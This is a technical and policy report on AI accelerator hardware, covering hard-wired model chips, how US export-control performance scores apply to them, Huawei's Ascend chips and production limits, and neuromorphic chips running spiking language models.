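Some models stay in use even after better ones of the same size appear, as ServeTheHome notes of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Companies build software around a model and don't always want to replace the model. The Next Platform also argues that major releases are becoming less frequent, which is hard to reconcile with Sequoia Capital's remark that models change every few weeks. Sequoia has a stake in Etched and so in flexible hardware, but Etched's history supports Sequoia's view, because Etched bet everything on the transformer and then decided within two years that its chips should run other architectures too.

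Etched's Sohu chip could have run each new transformer, but it would have lost its purpose if the architecture went out of use. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Taalas emerges from stealth*, Taalas is developing a process to turn any type of deep-learning model, including state-space models, into a chip. A change of architecture would not necessarily ruin Taalas, but an ordinary model release can make its existing chips obsolete.

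AMD can reduce the risk of obsolescence by hard-wiring only part of a system. In *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference*, Harold discusses a proposal to put the expert blocks of a mixture-of-experts model into fixed chips and leave attention and the cache to GPUs. The expert blocks hold most of the model's weights, so this would remove much of the memory traffic. It would also let developers improve how the system manages its cache without new chips. But retraining the experts would still mean replacing the fixed chips. XPU.pub concludes that hard-wiring may suit embedded devices that seldom need updates, but that for general computing the gains aren't worth that risk.

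### Scoring multipliers that never change

HC1 performs about 16 billion operations per token, so 17,000 tokens a second requires 272 trillion operations a second. The export score then depends on the bit length of those operations.

| Assumed bit length | TPP | Performance density | Treatment under 3A090 for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,088 | 1.3 | Not covered |
| 8 | 2,176 | 2.7 | Not covered |
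| 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | Needs advance notice |

All three scores are lower bounds, because they are based on a measured speed of 17,000 tokens a second, while the rule uses a chip's theoretical peak. Taalas lists HC1's die area, transistor count and server power on its product page, but no peak rate. At 8 bits, the chip would need a full licence if its peak were about 2.2 times the measured rate.

The peak rate of Taalas's HC1 chip could be many times the measured rate if the chip can process other users' tokens at the same time. Each token passes through the model's 32 layers in turn, and every layer's weights have their own place on the chip, so most of those circuits may be idle while HC1 generates text for one user.

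Bit length is also uncertain. HC1's weights have 3 or 6 bits, but the values it multiplies them by may have 8 or 16, and the larger bit length counts. If XPU.pub is right about the lookup table, the weights' own bit length could be that of the short entry stored in the ROM or that of the longer number it stands for.

Counting the operations is even harder. In the wire-sharing design described above, multiplying one input by 4,096 weights takes at most 16 multiplications, while an ordinary chip would perform 4,096. An exporter who counted only the physical multiplications could therefore report a score 256 times lower for the same output. Counting the multiplications that the chip replaces would fit the rule's purpose better, but the formula is based on a multiplier that accepts any two numbers, and HC1 may not contain one for each weight.

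The foundry rules include a simpler test based on transistor count. HC1 has 53 billion transistors, well above the 2025 limit of 30 billion. A designer without US approval or authorisation therefore couldn't have used this test to show that a similar chip fell outside the top tier, however low its TPP.

### Exporting, fixing and checking a fixed model

HC1 can't train a language model, because training changes the weights. At most, a developer could use it to help train an adapter, with another processor calculating the updates. But it could generate text for training other models. A hundred ten-card servers could produce 15 trillion tokens in about ten days, the same number used in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter training run. A leading developer would have little use for text from a small 2024 model, but text from a hard-wired frontier model might be valuable.

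Anyone who exports such a chip also exports the model. This hardly matters for Llama 3.1 8B, since Meta already publishes the weights. But if the model were secret, a buyer abroad could run it without an account that the developer could close. Copying the weights would be harder than running the model, but perhaps possible. Engineers have read older mask ROMs by removing a chip's layers and photographing the connections, and a well-funded laboratory might be able to do the same at 6 nanometres.

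Two chips with the same circuits and different weights would get the same TPP score, even if one contained a harmless chatbot and the other a model that could help build a weapon. Officials who wanted to treat them differently would need a separate rule for the model.

Fixing a flaw is also difficult. If a developer finds that a model gives dangerous advice, a cloud company can add a filter or load an adapter that teaches the model to refuse, but a card's owner who wants that advice can leave both out. Building refusals into the original weights would offer more protection, though an adapter could weaken those too. A full correction would mean fabricating new chips, which takes about two months, and then replacing every card.

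The same rigidity could help inspectors. Suppose two governments agree that a data centre may run only one approved model. With GPUs, an inspector has to monitor continuously what the operator is running, because the operator can load something else once the inspector leaves. With hard-wired chips, the inspector could clear the adapter memory, run a set of test prompts and compare the answers with those of a reference chip. An operator with only these chips couldn't secretly train a new model.

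The inspector would still have to make sure the building contained no other processors. A few test prompts might also fail to reveal a model altered to misbehave only in rare cases. Comparing sample chips with the approved metal layers under a microscope would be a stronger check, though it would destroy the samples. Adapters would need continuing supervision, because an operator could load a new one minutes after the visit.

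## Huawei and China's custom chips

Etched and Taalas gave up flexibility to gain speed, but Chinese companies have turned to their own AI chips mainly because they can't rely on buying Nvidia's. Huawei, which also makes telecoms equipment and phones, is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so it links hundreds or thousands of them into a single system. US limits on exports of finished chips don't affect how many Huawei can make, but controls on manufacturing equipment and memory do.

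### How the controls changed the market

In an open market, a Chinese cloud company would usually choose Nvidia's best GPU over a custom chip, because the GPU has better software and can run whatever model comes next. Export controls removed that option. A Chinese designer now has a large home market with little foreign competition, so it can recover the cost of a custom chip more easily. According to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*, custom chips also suit Chinese companies because most of their revenue comes from running models for many users, which benefits more from narrow optimisation than research does.

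Buyers also want a supplier they can rely on for several years. The United States has allowed some H200 sales to China since early 2026, but Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese government approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of domestic hardware, under a 70:30 ratio.

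The investment bank Morgan Stanley projected in May that Huawei would take 62% of China's domestic AI-chip market in 2026. Cambricon, a specialist chip company that sells the Siyuan 590 and 690, would take 14%. Baidu, which designs Kunlun chips, and Alibaba would take about 5% each. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, launched the Zhenwu M890 in 2026 and claims the chip is three times as fast as its predecessor.

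Morgan Stanley also found that Huawei's Ascend 950 cards and the Siyuan 690 generate 50–150% more tokens per second than the H20. Huawei's advantage must depend on the workload, because its best 950 has the same memory bandwidth as the H20 and so would generate text no faster for a single user. It can do about three and a half times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, which helps with long prompts and many simultaneous users.

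The move away from GPUs is less complete than The Next Web's headline suggests. Several Chinese companies make GPUs, and Huxiu cites a Reuters report that one of them, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year to 100,000. Huawei's chips are also becoming more like GPUs. The Ascend 950 supports the programming style that Nvidia's software relies on, and Huawei gave up some die area to support it. Export controls have changed whose chips Chinese companies buy more than they have limited the range of work those chips can do.

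### The Ascend chips

Huawei launched its first data-centre AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019. The 910C, its main product of 2025, has two large processor dies and 128 GB of HBM. It performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, roughly four-fifths of the H100's rate, but has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Huawei put its next-generation processor in two packages with different memory. The 950PR is meant for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The table compares them with Nvidia's chips, using the specifications Lockwood collected for the fastest version of each. The two speed rows use the earlier example of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights.

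| | 950PR | 950DT | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | 919 | 1,034 | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Time to read an 8,192-token prompt | 1.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Writing speed for one user | 23 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s |
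| TPP | 7,800 | 8,750 | 2,368 | 15,832 |

The 950PR processes the prompt almost as fast as the 950DT but generates the answer less than half as fast. An operator can therefore use a 950PR for the prompt and send the key-value cache to a 950DT, which generates the answer. The cache for 8,192 tokens is 1.3 GB, which takes little more than a millisecond to send at the advertised link speed of 1 TB/s in each direction.

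The reason to choose the 950PR is its price. Reuters reported in September that sellers were asking more than 80,000 yuan for a 950PR card and more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT. At those prices, the 950PR offers two to three times as much arithmetic per yuan as the 950DT.

The saving comes from the memory. Huawei calls both types of memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops. A purported image of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor for HBM. At the start of 2026, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, could produce LPDDR in volume but had very little HBM to sell. Splitting prefill and decode between two chips therefore looks like a way to ration HBM as well as to match each chip to its job.

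### A system of 384 chips against an Nvidia rack

Huawei's best-known system is the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the 910C chips across 16 racks. Nvidia's nearest equivalent in 2025, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 GPUs in one rack. Xu puts the Huawei system's computing speed at 300 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives a memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s for chips of the 910C's generation. The power figures and the Nvidia rack's computing speed are estimates from SemiAnalysis's April 2025 comparison of the two systems.

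| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 300 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | About 560 kW | About 145 kW | 3.9 |

Each Huawei chip has 31% of the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip and 40% of its memory bandwidth. Huawei needs 230 chips and about 336 kW to match the rack's arithmetic speed, or 2.3 times the rack's power. It needs only 180 chips and about 260 kW to match the rack's memory bandwidth, or 1.8 times the power. Huawei's disadvantage is therefore smaller in decode than in training.

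The extra electricity is affordable. The whole Huawei system would use 4.9 million kilowatt-hours if it ran at full power for a year. At an illustrative price of 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $340,000, or 4% of the $8.2 million that Lockwood gives as the system's price. A country with enough power stations can make up for older manufacturing by using more electricity, as long as it has enough chips.

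It is harder for Huawei to make up for slower links between chips by spending more. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 GPUs can send data to one another at 900 GB/s each at the same time. The CloudMatrix also lets all its chips transmit at full speed at once, but at only 400 GB/s each. Epoch AI explains that Huawei's larger systems can't let every chip do this. Its design for 8,192 chips joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods through another layer of switches, so messages between distant chips share connections that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows real work.

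The systems Huawei has shown so far are smaller than those it planned. Xu announced an 8,192-chip Atlas 950 for late 2026, but *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) described the version on display in July as a 1,024-card system. In September Huawei (2026) launched the Atlas 960E with up to 4,096 chips, about a quarter as many as in its 2025 plan for that generation. New optical connections cut the system's power use by more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per chip. The size of that saving shows that moving data between chips had clearly been using a good part of the power.

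### Training on Ascend and serving on it

Huawei has trained its own models on Ascend chips, including Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model from 2025 that used about 6,000 of them. Other developers' best-documented use of the chips is inference. Xu says Huawei's engineers worked through early 2025 to meet demand for DeepSeek's R1 on the 910B and 910C. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia chips.

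DeepSeek then tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In September, AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) cited analysts who said that Chinese model training still often relies on US chips.

Most of the known difficulties with Huawei's Ascend chips involve software. Developers program them with CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. CUDA is more mature and has far more users. Earlier Ascend chips were awkward to program and fetched data in blocks of 512 bytes, which wastes bandwidth when a program needs only a few scattered numbers. The Ascend 950 cuts the block to 128 bytes. Software can matter as much as the processor. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one serving program and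 9,228 with another.

Chinese developers are now helping to close the gap. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published a set of software components for Ascend, one of which lets programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips. Moving a whole model still takes tuning and testing, according to Huxiu. Huawei says it has 5,270 monthly active developers, AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports.

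Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers. If each system has 384 chips, that averages about 1,000 chips per customer. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands. A few customers may have far more than the average, but the figures are consistent with customers using Huawei's Ascend chips mostly for inference and smaller training jobs.

### How many chips Huawei can make

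Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate for 2026 by working out how many chips each of Huawei's memory sources could support. Its total of 1.5 million chips agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report on Huawei's own expectations. The last two columns convert the estimate into H100 equivalents, first by peak arithmetic speed and then by memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth |
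|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese LPDDR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 358,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | 411,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 287,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 1,152,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Counting memory bandwidth raises the share to only 5–6%. Other Chinese companies add little, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic computing power.

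Foreign memory supports 43% of the arithmetic in the table. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the US restriction took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The amount of smuggled memory is much less certain, since Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028, even though CXMT is expected to raise its HBM production many times over.

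The 2026 estimate may prove too high. In October Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that few 950PRs had reached the market and that systems with the 950DT were still in testing, with volume supply due at the end of the year or early in 2027. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei said in its keynote three weeks earlier that Ascend 950 systems were already in commercial use at scale, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's account. Without any 950DTs, the total would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

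Rising prices also suggest a shortage. Asking prices for the 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months, and Reuters attributed price increases across the industry to the cost of HBM. Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT would cost $20,000, which would give it as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's much faster B300. At 250,000 yuan, or roughly $35,000, it offers a little over half as much per dollar as the B300.

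Foundry capacity is the other limit. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, whose best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin GPU. SMIC also has to make the processors for Huawei's phones. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September that China's advanced capacity couldn't keep up with demand.

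Huawei made the 950's dies smaller because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which gives a D of 0.0026. At that defect rate, only 18% of dies the size of the 910C's, at 665 square millimetres, would work, compared with 35% at the 950's 400 square millimetres. The smaller die therefore doubles the amount of usable silicon from each wafer. It also leaves less room for arithmetic circuits on each chip, so Huawei has to link more chips together.

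### Controls on the tools and the memory

The 950DT's TPP is nearly twice the top-tier limit in 3A090, but the rule restricts shipments to China, and SMIC makes the chip there. Lowering the limit would keep more Nvidia chips out of China but would not reduce the number of Ascends there. The chip limits do affect Chinese designers who want to use foreign foundries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* found that the 2025 foundry rule made those foundries reluctant to take their orders, which sends more orders to SMIC.

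Controls on manufacturing equipment apply before any chip is made. The most important machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. China can't buy them, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. If a design needs lines 40 nanometres apart but the machine can print them no closer than 80, the foundry prints every second line, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres and prints the rest. Using two passes halves the number of wafers the machine can finish for that layer, and any error in aligning the passes can ruin the chip.

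That cost is the same whether the wafer holds GPUs, Huawei's Ascend chips or chips with a model wired into them. A control on lithography machines therefore doesn't need a definition of an AI chip, and a designer can't avoid it by giving a chip less arithmetic performance and more memory bandwidth.

Controls on HBM are easier to design around. Huawei did so with the 950PR, which is slow at decode as a result. SRAM designs like those of Groq and Cerebras would also avoid HBM, but they need many more wafers, and SMIC's wafers are already scarce.

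The equipment controls have gaps. SMIC keeps the machines it has already installed, and its production improves with practice. Rhodium Group cites an early 2025 report that the share of working chips on SMIC's Ascend line had doubled from 20% to 40% in a year. The United States forced American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines, but at that time Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines there. The companies argued that leaving would only create work for Chinese engineers trained on the same equipment.

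Enforcement has also failed at times. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a company called Sophgo. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The chip that established Huawei as an alternative to Nvidia therefore relied partly on the supply chain that the controls were meant to stop Huawei from using.

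Over the next decade, Huawei plans to stack two or more layers of processor circuitry, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Export rules don't cover most of the machines needed to align and bond the layers, although they do cover some of those needed for three or more layers. Huawei will try the method on phone chips first and expects to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia is due to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

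### Did the controls help Huawei?

One view is that the United States gave Huawei a market it couldn't have won in open competition. Nvidia warned investors in August that its exclusion from China's data centres was helping rivals gain customers and developers. Xu believes, based on figures Huawei hasn't published, that Ascend now has a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia. Jensen Huang has called the loss of the market a "horrible outcome" for the United States because it ends Chinese developers' dependence on CUDA. The software DeepSeek published in September is the best evidence for this view, since DeepSeek would have had little reason to write it if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

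The opposing view is that a protected market is of limited use to Huawei if it can't make enough chips to supply it. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reports that domestic chips still can't fully replace Nvidia's H200. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the new US policy would let China buy just under a million H200s. Measured by peak arithmetic performance, that is more than Huawei's entire 2026 output. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

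The two views mostly concern different controls. Limits on finished chips increased demand for Ascend, while limits on tools and memory held back its supply. A government could in principle relax the limits on finished chips and keep the others, which is roughly what the H200 policy does. That would restore China's dependence on Nvidia only if Chinese buyers were free to return, and Tang and Tran see no sign that the H200 sales have weakened Beijing's push for domestic chips. Huawei was also making Ascend chips three years before the first version of 3A090, so the controls sped up an existing programme.

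On present evidence, the controls have left China with far less computing power than it would have with free access to Nvidia's chips, and Huawei can't make up the difference. But the controls also reduce US influence over Chinese software and hardware, and lifting them later may not restore it. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that US policymakers had already accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a worthwhile trade-off and were now trying to confine China's chip companies to their home market. So far, the shortage of Chinese chips has kept them there. Malaysia was considering Huawei's 910C for its national AI programme in September 2026, but Huawei says it has no plans for a full expansion abroad while it can't meet demand in China.

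## Neuromorphic chips and spiking models

Huawei and Nvidia compete to make chips that multiply large matrices as fast as possible. Neuromorphic chips are partly modelled on the brain. They keep memory next to the circuits that compute, and many compute only when a signal arrives. Researchers have used them mainly to simulate brains and to process data from sensors and robots, but some now run small language models on them. One group of researchers argues that AI rules based on counting operations don't work for such systems.

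### How a spiking neuron works

In an ordinary neural network, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a number. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time and outputs either nothing or a brief signal called a spike. The usual version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, stores one number, its potential. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give several forms of the update rule. The simplest is:

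new potential = λ × old potential + new input

The neuron spikes when its potential reaches a threshold, and the old potential then counts as zero in the next step. The leak factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly earlier inputs fade. With a λ of 0.5 and a threshold of 10, six steps might look like this:

| Step | Input | Potential | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 × 6 + 6 = 9 | No |
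| 3 | 6 | 0.5 × 9 + 6 = 10.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 (after the reset) | No |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 × 8 + 0 = 4 | No |

Three inputs of 6 in a row make the neuron spike, but a single input of 8 doesn't, and half of it leaks away by the next step.

Spikes can save energy because most neurons are silent most of the time. Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others. An ordinary chip multiplies every output by every weight, which takes a million multiplications even if most outputs are zero. On an event-driven chip, a silent neuron sends no message and the chip doesn't fetch its weights. If 50 neurons spike, the chip fetches 50,000 weights and adds them up. It doesn't need to multiply, because each spike has a value of 1.

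The saving shrinks if the network needs many steps to reach an answer. With 50 spikes in each of 20 steps, the neuromorphic chip fetches a million weights in total, as many as the ordinary chip. Additions use less energy than multiplications, but AI chips use most of their energy to move data, so the number of fetches matters more.

GPUs gain little from this kind of sparsity. They process numbers in large regular blocks, while the silent neurons are scattered unpredictably.

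### Loihi 2, SpiNNaker 2 and NorthPole

Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip built for spiking networks. Each of its 120 cores has its own memory and can simulate up to 8,192 neurons, which send messages only when their output isn't zero. The largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses (connections between neurons) and draws at most 2,600 watts, less than the maximum for four H100s.

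SpiNNaker 2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, simulates neurons in software on 152 small ARM processors per chip. Each chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons in one-millisecond steps. Each processor also has a unit for ordinary matrix multiplication, so the chip can run conventional neural networks, alone or combined with spiking ones. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the chip's peak speed as 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The planned full machine will have 10 million processors on about 70,000 chips, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). Its peak arithmetic speed would equal that of only about 160 H100s.

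IBM's NorthPole is often listed with neuromorphic chips, but it doesn't use spikes. It is a clocked digital chip that multiplies ordinary matrices of 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers. Its design draws on the brain by giving each of its 256 cores its own memory. The chip has 224 MB of memory in total and keeps all of a model's weights there, so it has more in common with Groq's chips than with Loihi 2.

The export score is easy to calculate for SpiNNaker 2 and NorthPole. For Loihi 2, the calculation below divides Hala Point's rate of 380 trillion synapses per second by its number of chips, and counts each synapse processed as one multiplication and one addition.

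| | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker 2 | NorthPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-driven | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 0.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 208 trillion |
| TPP | 5 | 36 | 1,670 |

None of the three chips falls under 3A090. NorthPole's TPP is just above 1,600, where the performance density limit is 3.2, but its 800-square-millimetre die gives it a density of only about 2.1. About ten NorthPole chips would match the peak 8-bit arithmetic of one H100.

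### Models with a memory of fixed size

Transformers are awkward for chips with little memory because the key-value cache grows with every token. Linear attention avoids this. In any form of attention, each token has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds its content. A later token sends out a query, and the model returns a mixture of the values whose keys match it best. An ordinary transformer compares the query with every stored key and then applies a function called softmax to the results. If a designer leaves out the softmax, the sum over all earlier tokens can be regrouped so that the chip only has to keep a running total, S:

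S (new) = S (old) + key × value

output = query × S

Here S is a small matrix, and "key × value" means multiplying each entry of the key by each entry of the value. If the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 5), S then has the rows (2, 5) and (0, 0). A second token with the key (0, 1) and the value (7, 1) changes the rows to (2, 5) and (7, 1). The query (1, 0) now returns (2, 5), the first token's value.

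If a third token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value (4, 0), the top row becomes (6, 5). The same query now returns this sum, and the model can no longer separate the two values. Models with linear attention are therefore worse at recalling exact details from long texts, and many designs keep some layers of ordinary attention to compensate.

State-space models such as Mamba work similarly, but the old contents of their state fade as new ones arrive. This fading is similar to the leak in a spiking neuron, and some forms of linear attention include it too. The state can stay in the memory beside the arithmetic units however long the text becomes.

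### NorthPole against GPUs

IBM's main language-model result uses an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters, derived from one of its Granite models. IBM reduced the model's weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers) to 4 bits and spread it over 16 NorthPole cards in one server. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports the system's speed and power use. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) compares the result with one for an H100.

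| | 16 NorthPole cards | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous users | 28 | 1 |
| Total output | 28,356 tokens/s | 406 tokens/s |
| Time per token for each user | 0.99 ms | 2.46 ms |
| Power | 672 W | 700 W |
| Tokens per joule | 42.2 | 0.58 |

NorthPole appears to be 73 times as energy-efficient as the H100, but it was serving 28 users and the H100 only one. At 4 bits, the model's weights take up 1.5 GB, which the H100 could read more than 2,000 times a second, so at 406 tokens a second it was far from its memory-bandwidth limit. If the H100 could have served 28 users without slowing down, it would have produced about 11,400 tokens a second, and NorthPole's advantage would have been 2.6-fold. The H100 would have slowed down somewhat, so the real advantage is larger than 2.6-fold, but probably much closer to that than to 73-fold.

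The difference in response time is more convincing. NorthPole generated a token for each of its 28 users in less than half the time the H100 took for its only user. It did this with chips made on a 12-nanometre process, several generations older than the H100's, but used 16 times as much silicon.

Larger models need many more cards. DeBole and colleagues fit an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 cards and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 440. The 440 cards fill 28 servers in two racks. At 4 bits per weight, 120 billion parameters take up 60 GB, which would fit in the memory of a single H100.

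### A language model without matrix multiplication

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran most of a 370-million-parameter language model on Loihi 2. Each weight in the model's matrices is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a shared scaling factor. To apply the weights (1, 0, −1) to the inputs (3, 5, 2), the chip adds the 3, skips the 5 and subtracts the 2. About 35% of the weights are zero, so the chip can skip much of the work.

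The model replaces attention with a layer that updates a fixed-size state. Each entry of the new state is a blend of its old value and new content, in proportions that the model calculates for each token. If the old value is 8, the new content is 4 and the model keeps three-quarters of the old value, the result is 7. The model therefore still does some multiplication, but only between pairs of single numbers.

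The model has 24 blocks, each on its own chip. The table gives speeds for a single user. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips | Without matrix multiplication, 370 million parameters | 41.5 | 0.41 J |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Qwen2.5, 500 million parameters | 12.6–15.4 | 0.79–1.2 J |
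| H100 | Same as on Loihi 2 | 13.2–13.5 | About 10 J |

Loihi 2 was about three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half the energy or less, but it ran a weaker model. On six standard tests, the model without matrix multiplication that ran on Loihi 2 averaged 39.6%, and the Qwen model on the Jetson averaged 51.1%. Random guessing would score about 33%.

The H100 result is a poor guide to what a GPU can do. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up 0.74 GB, so the H100's memory could supply them about 4,500 times a second. The test reached only 0.3% of that rate, which suggests that the software was slow. When processing a 16,000-token prompt, the same H100 handled 84,600 tokens a second, compared with 6,632 for Loihi 2, and used about a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2.

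Abreu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They had not yet put the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back on the chips, and they expected the whole model to need 31 chips, or about 12 million parameters per chip. At the same rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 5,900 chips, or about five Hala Point systems.

The measured energy per token was also seven times the 0.059 joules estimated from a single chip. The size of that error matters because many claims about spiking models depend on estimates for hardware that nobody has built.

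### SpikingBrain

The largest well-documented spiking language models were developed on GPUs. Pan, Feng and their colleagues, mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, into two SpikingBrain models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They trained each on roughly 150 billion tokens, using hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. Training the 7-billion-parameter model used 23.4% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic throughput, close to the 25.8% the researchers measured on Nvidia A800s.

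The conversion had two main parts. The researchers first replaced most or all of the ordinary attention with linear attention and with sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance before it. They then turned each activation into a spike count by dividing it by a threshold and rounding. With a threshold of 2, an activation of 10.3 becomes 5. A neuromorphic chip could receive this as five spikes. It could also receive it in binary, as 101, using two spikes over three steps, one worth 1 and the other worth 4.

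A GPU treats the 5 as a whole number and multiplies it by the weights as usual, so spikes don't explain the speed gains that Pan and colleagues measured. With a million-token prompt, the smaller model produced its first token 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5-7B because linear and sliding-window attention need far less computation on long texts.

Pan and colleagues estimate that an event-driven chip would use 0.034 picojoules where conventional 8-bit arithmetic uses 0.23, a saving of 85%. They acknowledge that this assumes idealised hardware. The estimate also excludes the energy used to fetch weights from memory, a step the chip can skip only for the 18.4% of inputs that produce no spikes. If the weights were in off-chip memory, where fetching them takes far more energy than using them, the overall saving would be closer to 18% than to 85%.

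The conversion also made the models somewhat worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for its Qwen parent. The 76-billion-parameter model scored 73.6%, slightly below its much smaller parent, which got 75.3% in that comparison. The converted models' scores are for versions without spikes. Adding spikes lowered the average score on a set of seven tests by another one to two percentage points.

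### Spiking models in 2026

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) achieved the strongest spiking result of 2026 on a range of tests. They converted Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model with only 14 billion tokens of further pretraining. Converting both this model and a version that handles images took fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about nine days on 32 GPUs.

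The new model recovers most of its parent's general ability but less of its skill at harder tasks. It scored 69.0% on MMLU, compared with 73.1% for the base version of Qwen3-4B, and 50.9% against 62.3% on a test of recall from 32,000-token texts. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, its reasoning version solved 33% of the problems, or 47% after additional training, while Qwen's reasoning model solved 77%.

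Its neuromorphic results again come from simulation. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, circuits for the spiking version used 70.6% less area and, at 500 MHz, 46.5% less power than conventional 8-bit circuits. These savings would be useful, but they are much smaller than the 43-fold gain over 16-bit arithmetic that the first SpikingBrain paper estimated.

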